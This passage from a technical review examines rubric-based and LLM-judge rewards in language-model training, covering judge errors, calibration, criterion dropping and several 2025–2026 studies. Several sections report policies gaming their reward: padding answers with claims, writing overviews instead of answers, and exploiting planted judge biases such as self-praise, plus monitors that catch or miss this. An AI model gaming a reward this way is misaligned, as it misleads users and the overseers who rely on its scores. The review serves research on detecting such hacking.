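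One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The table applies the prompt's rubric, with its one negative criterion reworded as a positive one, to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full dose, 780 milliequivalents (mEq), and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, a safe dose according to the reference answer, and explains this choice but doesn't show any calculations.

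| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 1 | No | Yes |
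| **Reward** | | 13/23 = 0.57 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The answer with the unsafe dose gets the higher reward even though the judge has made no mistake. The rewards depend heavily on the weights. In training, Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls like the last criterion. With those weights, the two answers score almost the same (0.51 and 0.49).

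A judge can also misread a criterion. If answer A mentions 150 mEq in passing and the judge credits it with recommending that dose, the answer's reward rises to 0.78. A better judge would avoid this mistake but would still apply a bad rubric faithfully. Gupta and Joshi count both misread criteria and bad rubrics among the errors of rubric rewards. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that the usual remedies act during training and leave the rubric's own defects in place, so it repairs the rubrics before training starts.

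### Rubrics written with and without a reference answer

A language model usually writes the rubrics too, and Gunjal and colleagues tested how much help it needs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and evaluated it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the runs with rubrics, it read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

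| What the judge received besides the prompt and the answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

Policies scored about four points higher when the model writing the rubrics had the reference answer. Without it, rubrics from GPT-4o trained a policy that scored 34.2%, and rubrics from five other models gave 31.1% to 32.7%. The results don't include a measure of variation between runs, so the one-point gap between physicians' rubrics and the best synthetic ones probably means little. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors policies trained with them. But rubric rewards also beat direct scoring on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative.

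Rubrics helped a weak judge most. In a separate set of medical runs where judges scored answers directly, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 22.0% on HealthBench, and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 25.3%. With rubrics, those scores rose to 26.7% and 27.9%. But a bigger judge didn't reliably train a better policy. With rubrics, policies trained with the 14B and 32B judges scored 25.0% and 26.2%, both below the 7B judge's policy.

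### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with conventional reward models. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote each checklist by listing the ways that several answers of varying quality could fail. The same model then scored each new answer from 0 to 100 on each item, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that a program could check, such as the number of commas, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

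They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers, keeping the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. For the two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, they kept the 40% with the largest score difference. The first two tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare general chat answers, with corrections for style or length.

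| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| 72B judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

On RewardBench, the checklist judge was clearly less accurate than the reward models in most categories. It chose the better answer in 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork. Yet the policy trained with the checklist judge was better at following instructions. This fits the earlier comparisons in which RewardBench accuracy did not predict which reward trains the best policy.

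However, the more accurate Skywork trained the better policy on both chat benchmarks, so the table as a whole is not evidence that inaccurate judges are better, even if its first two columns suggest it. Checklists reward an answer for meeting each stated requirement, which the instruction-following tests also measure. The RewardBench figures may also understate the training judge's accuracy, because the researchers wrote the checklists for that test without looking at candidate answers. Checklists written that way trained a worse policy on FollowBench (72.8 instead of 75.3).

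The second and third rows give the clearest comparison. The judge was the same model with nearly the same instructions in both, and adding a checklist improved the policy on every test, so the improvement came from the criteria rather than the judge's general ability.

In early runs, policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. To fix this, Viswanathan and colleagues added one maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct response in a suitable tone, without off-topic material.

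### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical or science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the gold standard. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on the policy's answers with the panel's majority:

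| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. Because the untrained policy met only about 30% of the medical criteria by weight, GPT-4o-mini accepted roughly 15% of unmet medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B about 7%.

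To track these errors during training, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 steps. At each test, they took the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous test, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

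A judge with 10% false acceptances starts out with 39% of its new credits wrong. Most of the criteria that an answer could newly earn are ones it still doesn't meet, so even a modest error rate among these can produce a large share of the new credits. This could also explain part of the rise, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, wrong credits make up a larger share of the new ones even if the judge gets no worse. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring, over all criteria, the share that the training judge credits and a stronger judge from another model family rejects.

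Other evidence suggests the decline was real. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 on HealthBench by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says it lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give about 20%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Under the weak judge, wrong credits grew in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

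The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, and training didn't change the mix. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out the required support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different claim.

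Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and the training judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the credits the panel marked wrong may have been right. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. That gap of four to six points looks small given how badly its policies fared. However, the comparison used answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

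### A stopping signal without a second judge

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric visible and with it hidden. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

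$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{hidden}} - \ell_{\text{visible}}\right)$$

The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, $\Delta$ stopped rising midway through training, while the judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end.

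This test also showed that writing good answers to a known rubric was only a small part of the difficulty. The untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38 without it. Training had to teach the policy to guess the rubric's criteria. But $\Delta$ only measures whether the policy is moving toward the rubric, so it won't show a problem if the rubric itself is wrong.

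### Judges that prefer the untrained model

Training on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge produced few wrong credits and raised the policy's panel score and HealthBench result. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

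| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding what an answer contains and rarely penalizing what it should leave out. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but it can't list every way an answer could be wrong, vague or long-winded. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Training raised the share of these criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about correctness or things to avoid, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims,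 including more false ones.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more weight on errors. Gunjal and colleagues tried nearly the reverse by removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, and the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that model-written pitfalls are too vague to penalize bad answers well. HealthBench may also be the wrong test for this, since 76.1% of its weight rewards answers for including content.

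The 78.4% also calls for some caution. No people took part in the comparison, and the judges without the rubric were told to count false claims, rate conciseness separately, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they were not neutral, because they describe almost exactly what was wrong with the trained policy. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 82% of the main prompts but on only 57% of HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

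Still, the comparison between judges supports the idea that a more reliable judge trains a better policy, although every trained policy was rated below the model it started from. In medicine, training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points, and training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. Rubrics also failed to prevent reward hacking with the 14B judge in Meta's experiment.

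### How soon policies find a planted bias

Even with a good rubric, a judge may have a taste for something the rubric never mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such tastes on purpose. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another looked only for a chosen trait. The reward was

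$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The traits were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to collect the bonus instead of improving.

They tested each trait on instruction-following prompts (the VerInstruct dataset) and on HealthBench. In two of the eight runs (blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), the policy never learned to exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the trait by chance. The table shows the other six runs.

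| Prompts | Trait | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The last column gives the odds that a good answer had the trait during the first 60 steps, divided by the odds that a bad one did. If 20% of good answers and 33% of bad ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. Policies found a bias later when its trait was more common in bad answers, because answers with the trait then tended to get lower rubric scores. The order was the same with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0. However, this pattern comes from only six runs, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a trait is,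 which mattered in the arithmetic experiments with trigger words.

Once a policy had found a trait, the share of answers with it usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B also produced it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with 95% or more for the other traits.

As in Meta's experiment, a short run could have missed the problem. A 300-step run, the length Gunjal and colleagues used, would have ended before either policy learned self-praise, the most damaging bias. That bias cut the HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

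An outside LLM judge didn't always penalize self-praise. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct prompts scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias, although its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7. Self-praise was also part of the strategy that earned undeservedly high scores from the gold judge in Meta's experiment.

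Wang and colleagues had more success with an AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs. It detected the problem in all six runs without access to the separate rubric score, and placed the start within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three of the six runs.

### Dropping criteria that the judge grades inconsistently

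Yin, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities tried to make rubric rewards more repeatable, then asked human experts which policy they preferred (*RAR²*, 2026).

They start from the fact that a judge often changes its mind about the same answer. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the judge checks every criterion on every answer five times. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a given answer on a given criterion. The variance of a single verdict $v$ then has two parts:

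$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first part comes from stable differences between answers, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. Averaging $K$ verdicts leaves the first part alone and divides the second by $K$. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences:

$$\rho_K = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]/K}$$

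Suppose the judge passes half of the answers 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The stable part is 0.09 and the noise in an average of five verdicts is 0.032, so $\rho_5$ is 0.74. If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, the stable part is 0.01 and the noise is 0.048, so $\rho_5$ is 0.17. In the second case, most of the difference between the averages would be due to chance.

Sixteen answers are too few to measure $\rho_5$ precisely, so the researchers use a statistical model to estimate the probability that it is at least one half. If that probability is below 0.55, they drop the criterion for all 16 answers and calculate the reward from the remaining criteria. They always keep criteria with very large weights and those with too little evidence either way.

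### Whether reliability alone changed

The comparison policy was trained with the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the same rubrics, and the same averaging over five verdicts. The only difference was whether criteria were dropped, which makes this a much cleaner contrast than replacing one judge with another. The table gives average scores over three runs for Qwen3-4B. PRBench contains finance and law questions, and GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers to these, using the complete rubrics.

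| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | PRBench, standard | PRBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 |
| All, with more weight where answers differ (POW3R) | 47.7 | 41.9 | 19.9 |
| Some dropped at random | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 |
| Unreliable ones dropped (RAR²) | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 |

The method also favors criteria that separate answers well, because $\rho_K$ depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how consistent the judge is. POW3R, an earlier method, favors such criteria without measuring consistency, and it achieved between 40% and 70% of the improvement in these columns. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of the benefit may come from separating answers better rather than from a more reliable judge.

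The random control shows that dropping criteria at random does harm. It isn't quite a fair comparison, though, because it removed the same criteria from a prompt throughout training, while RAR² makes a new selection each time. A permanent gap in the rubric is easier for a policy to exploit. The method in *Rubric Dropout*, which makes a new random selection at every step, would have been a better control.

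The results were also sensitive to the cutoff. At 0.40, the method dropped under 2% of criteria and scored 46.7 on HealthBench, barely more than with every criterion kept. At 0.70, it dropped about 26% of the HealthBench criteria and scored 44.6, less than with every criterion kept.

### What the experts preferred

For the human comparison, the two Qwen3-4B policies, one trained on all criteria and one with RAR², answered the same 100 test questions from HealthBench and 100 from PRBench. Experts chose the better answer to each question or declared a tie, without knowing which policy had written which.

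| Questions | Preferred RAR² | Tie | Preferred training on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| PRBench | 79 | 3 | 18 |

Chance can't plausibly explain these margins. They are some of the best evidence so far that a more reliable reward trains a policy people prefer, since the training judge, the rubrics and the starting model were the same. The experts also judged overall quality rather than adherence to the rubric, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy the criteria would have had no special advantage.

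However, the margins are surprisingly large for policies whose rubric scores differ by about three points. In the earlier test of a policy before and after reinforcement learning, people saw no difference on about 41% of prompts, but here there were far fewer ties between two trained versions of one model. Perhaps training on the noisy criteria gave the comparison policy habits that experts dislike and rubrics don't measure. The paper doesn't report how many experts judged each pair or how often they agreed, and it compares only one policy per method, so I'd want to see the result repeated before relying on the size of the margins.

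The researchers also report that dropping criteria raised the reward's agreement with experts on PRBench from 72.2% to 95.9%. For the second figure, experts could also mark a criterion as one that should not count for an answer, and a dropped criterion counted as agreement only if they had done so. But dropping alone can't produce such a rise. The original verdicts were wrong on 27.8% of items, and RAR² dropped only 15.1% of them. If all the dropped items had been errors, nearly 13% of items should still have been wrong, yet the remaining disagreements come to under 3%. For at least a tenth of the items, either the judge's verdict or the experts' label must have differed between the two measurements. The 95.9% is therefore poor evidence for why the method works, though this doesn't affect the blind comparison of policies.

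Making a judge more repeatable can make it less accurate. When the researchers made the judge always choose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with ordinary sampling at high reasoning effort. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time would pass the reliability test perfectly. Even the newest judges are not fully repeatable. When GPT-6 Astra graded 100 PRBench answers four times, the total varied for 24 of them. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, it varied for 60.

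The experts never saw answers from the untrained model. Their verdict shows that dropping unreliable criteria improved on ordinary rubric training, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, ordinary rubric training left policies worse than their starting point, according to judges without the rubric. Yin and colleagues' training reward included a penalty for long answers, which may have prevented the worst of this decline. Showing the experts a third set of answers, from Qwen3-4B before training, would have revealed whether it did.

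## Judges that state how confident they are

Yin and colleagues measured their judge's uncertainty by asking it the same question five times. A judge can also report its uncertainty directly, by giving the probability that an answer is good. If those probabilities are calibrated, training can give more weight to the judge's more confident verdicts. But LLM judges tend to be overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the confidence of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 clustered between 90% and 100%, while their accuracy was well below that.

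### One response group with calibrated and overconfident scores

Suppose a judge scores eight answers to a mathematics problem, three ending with 42 and five with 36. The judge favors 42, and in cases like this the result it favors is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. A calibrated judge gives each answer ending with 42 a score of 0.6 and each answer ending with 36 a score of 0.4. An overconfident judge that also favors 42 might give 0.95 and 0.05. Each advantage in the table is the answer's score minus the group's mean score, as in Dr. GRPO.

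| Answers | Calibrated score | Advantage | Overconfident score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ending in 42 | 0.60 | +0.125 | 0.95 | +0.563 |
| Five ending in 36 | 0.40 | −0.075 | 0.05 | −0.338 |

An answer key would give the first three answers an advantage of +0.625 if 42 is right and −0.625 if 36 is right. Weighted by 60% and 40%, that averages +0.125, which is what the calibrated judge gives. The same holds for any group in which each score $r_i$ equals the chance that the answer is good. If $r_i^*$ is the correct reward, then

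$$\mathbb{E}[r_i^* - \bar{r}^* \mid \text{scores}] = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The overconfident judge pushes the policy 4.5 times as hard, and in 40% of such groups it pushes in the wrong direction. These mistakes partly cancel over many groups, but a verdict that is close to a guess influences the policy almost as much as a well-supported one.

Standard GRPO removes this difference because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1.29 and −0.77 with either judge. Without that division, calibration should matter more, but it also slows training when the judge's confidence is low, because the scores are then close together.

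### Two readouts of a 27B model

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge they call a decision model, made by their employer, FuturixAI. It is based on Qwen3.8-27B, with an extra output layer that reads the model's internal activations and returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. FuturixAI trained it for general decision making, not on data for reward models. They compared it with a baseline judge, the original Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt. The baseline's score came from the probabilities it gave to the option letters as the next word, which is the usual way to get a probability from an LLM judge.

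The researchers averaged both judges' probabilities over the two option orders and then corrected them with the same procedure. If $p$ is the averaged probability of "correct", the reward is

$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The researchers chose $a$ and $b$ for each judge using 1,024 labeled answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems, and kept both values fixed during training. With these values, a raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85 for the decision model and 0.69 for the conventional judge, whose high scores had been less trustworthy.

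After this correction, the two judges had similar calibration errors on the labeled answers, 0.048 and 0.062. The gap was wider on the answers that each policy wrote during training, where the errors were 0.074 and 0.141.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soft-SVeRL* that what matters is a judge's calibration on the current policy's answers, especially when the policy judges itself. Such a policy may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most easily. When they trained a self-judging policy without safeguards, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, probably because it had come to accept almost everything it wrote.

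Other evidence suggests that a model's activations contain better judgments than its words. When Xie and colleagues tested their small judge without the classifier that reads its activations, its macro-F1 on science questions dropped from 0.835 to 0.443 for written verdicts and 0.449 for yes/no probabilities. But only the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the model on such labels raised its written verdicts to 0.708, so the labels explain much of the gap.

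### What the policies learned

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with each judge and with two controls. One control used the answer key as the reward. The other gave each answer a random reward of 0 or 1, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards. All final scores come from answer keys.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
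| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Conventional judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

Both judges clearly improved the policy, and the random control shows that training alone doesn't explain the improvement. A judge that never saw a reference answer did about as well as the answer key. On the hardest of the test's five levels, the decision model's policy improved from 44.8% to 51.7%.

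The lead over the conventional judge is much less certain, at 1.3 points with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Halfway through training, at step 50, the conventional judge's policy was ahead by 0.9 points. Two evaluations of the same saved policy gave 74.85% and 73.90%, so differences of about a point can come from the evaluation alone. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs, since each reward had only one. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

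The policies trained with the decision model and with the answer key both learned to reason at greater length, while the conventional judge's policy did not. This may reflect a real difference, but with only one run per reward, it too could be chance.

### Why better calibration made little difference

The researchers' explanation is that the policy's answers gave the decision model few chances to help. In 57% of the 3,200 response groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so ranking them could not teach the policy to be correct more often. In the other 1,400 or so groups, the decision model did rank answers better than the conventional judge. When only one answer was right, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the conventional judge.

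Another likely reason is that much of the conventional judge's calibration error is harmless in GRPO. Throughout training, the judge's average score was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, which accounts for most of its calibration error of 0.141. GRPO's update was unaffected by any part of that error that lowered all eight scores equally.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of calibration from that of ranking, because the decision model was better at both. The judges differ in more than their output layers. When the researchers trained new output layers for both models on the same labels, the decision model still judged answers better, so FuturixAI's training had improved its activations as well. A cleaner test would train one policy on the decision model's raw probabilities and another on the corrected ones. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so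 any difference between the policies, beyond the variation between runs, would come from calibration.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

The decision model's calibration was worse on harder problems. The researchers selected 1,758 training problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight attempts, and trained new policies on them for 50 steps. The decision model gave answers from the policy trained with its rewards an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

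It helps explain this that 36% of the labeled answers used for the correction were correct. A judge corrected to match that share gives scores that are too high when the true share is lower. If nothing else about the answers changes, a score of 0.5 that was right on the first set should be about 0.27 on the second. Scores would be too low when the true share is higher, and the decision model's scores were slightly low on the full training set. A fixed correction can't stay exact while the policy improves, because the share of correct answers changes.

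For these hard problems, the reward also included partial credit. The judge estimated which step contained the first error, and the reward added up to half of the missing credit, depending on how much of the solution came before that step. If the judge gives an answer a 0.2 chance of being correct and expects the first error halfway through, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. The judge did find real errors, because the policy reached the right result 13.3% of the time when it restarted failed solutions just before the flagged step, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about equal.

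| Reward, on hard problems only | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 75.3% |
| Decision model's probability and partial credit | 74.1% |
| Answer key and decision model's partial credit | 75.7% |

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the decision model's lower score to overconfidence. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. But the average probability for wrong answers must have been below the overall average of 0.28, so at least 0.13 of the 0.41 was partial credit. The differences between the three policies are also too small to rank them.

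The correction didn't transfer equally well to other subjects. When the decision model gave an answer a raw probability above 0.9, the answer was right 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time in programming. Refitting $a$ and $b$ on 100 labeled programs reduced the calibration error for programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

These results are harder to interpret for tasks judged by preference, because all the policies in this experiment learned mathematics, where "80% likely to be correct" has a definite meaning. For an essay, the nearest equivalent might be the share of people who would accept it, and developers would need several ratings per essay to check that. A conventional reward model was also more accurate than the decision model on two fixed tests of preference pairs, scoring 95.1% to 89.1% on one and 89.4% to 85.2%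 on the other.

### The same judge with and without its uncertainty

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, came closer to testing confidence alone by using one judge in two ways. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns probabilities rather than text. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. In one condition, the reward for an answer to such a request was one minus the probability that the answer was harmful. In the other, the reward was 1 if this probability was below one half and 0 otherwise. Each condition had two runs.

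| | Probability as reward | Rounded to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response groups with eight equal rewards | 75%, 70% | 92%, 92% |
| Typical standard deviation in the other groups, early in training | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench (28.7% before training) | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, early and late in training | 1.5% to 0.5%, 1.7% to 1.3% | 2.4% to 3.9%, 2.0% to 3.7% |

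Keeping the probabilities worked better than rounding them, though on HarmBench the advantage was large in only one of the two runs. In the last row, harmful answers that the judge missed became rarer with probabilities and more common with rounded rewards. Lee and colleagues point out that rounding leaves most groups with no signal and gives the others an oversized one. The oversized signal matters less than it seems, because they used standard GRPO, which evens out the difference in spread between the two kinds of reward. A more plausible reason for the advantage is that probabilities give more groups a signal.

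The rates of harmful answers in the last row come from a second model, Qwen3Guard, which was too strict. In two other runs with probability rewards, human annotators checked answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had passed, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other (kappa = 0.21). The true rates are probably much lower, and the comparison between the two columns holds only if Qwen3Guard was too strict to a similar degree in both.

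Neither reward improved the policy in general. When another LLM compared their answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's, the probability-trained policies won 23% and 34% of the comparisons, and the other policies did about as badly. The reward had covered only harm and refusals. Adding Jev's rating of helpfulness on ordinary prompts raised the win rates to 59% and 53%.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

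Researchers can also use a judge's uncertainty to choose when to call a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is more accurate but far slower. The fast model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 pairs of answers labeled by people, estimates the difference in quality between two answers.

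There are two reasons why such a model can be unsure. People may disagree about the pair, in which case a stronger judge has little to add. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, and then a stronger judge may well know better. Xu and colleagues measure only the second kind. The model turns each pair into a list of numbers $\phi$, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

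The matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the training pairs, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale. The value of $u$ stays close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. The model divides its estimated difference by $u$. If $u$ is 1.4, an estimate of 1.5 shrinks to 1.07, and the corresponding chance that the first answer is better falls from 82% to 74%.

During training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, which make six pairs. If $u$ is above a threshold for a pair, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers, and its verdict counts as a difference of 2, 0 or −2. Otherwise, the difference is the fast model's estimate. An answer's advantage is its average difference from the other three answers, so a single verdict from DeepSeek-R1 can outweigh the fast model's other estimates. For example, if the fast model puts an answer ahead of the others by 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, its advantage is +0.2.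 If the last pair goes to DeepSeek-R1 instead and the answer loses, its advantage becomes −0.57.

On fixed answers, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random. The fast model alone was right on 68.0% of the pairs in RM-Bench. Sending the most uncertain 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. DeepSeek-R1 alone was right on 88.1%.

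The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several thresholds. In each control run, they sent about the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but picked them at random. LLM judges did all the grading. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Choice of pairs | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 24.5% | 22.3% |
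| None | – | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6% | Uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 6.4% | Random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 9.0% | Uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.3% | Random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 18.3% | Uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5% | Random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Choosing uncertain pairs did better than random choice in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the Arena-Hard figures have 95% intervals of about ±2 points, and the six comparisons come from only three pairs of policies. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, random choice was slightly ahead in one of three comparisons.

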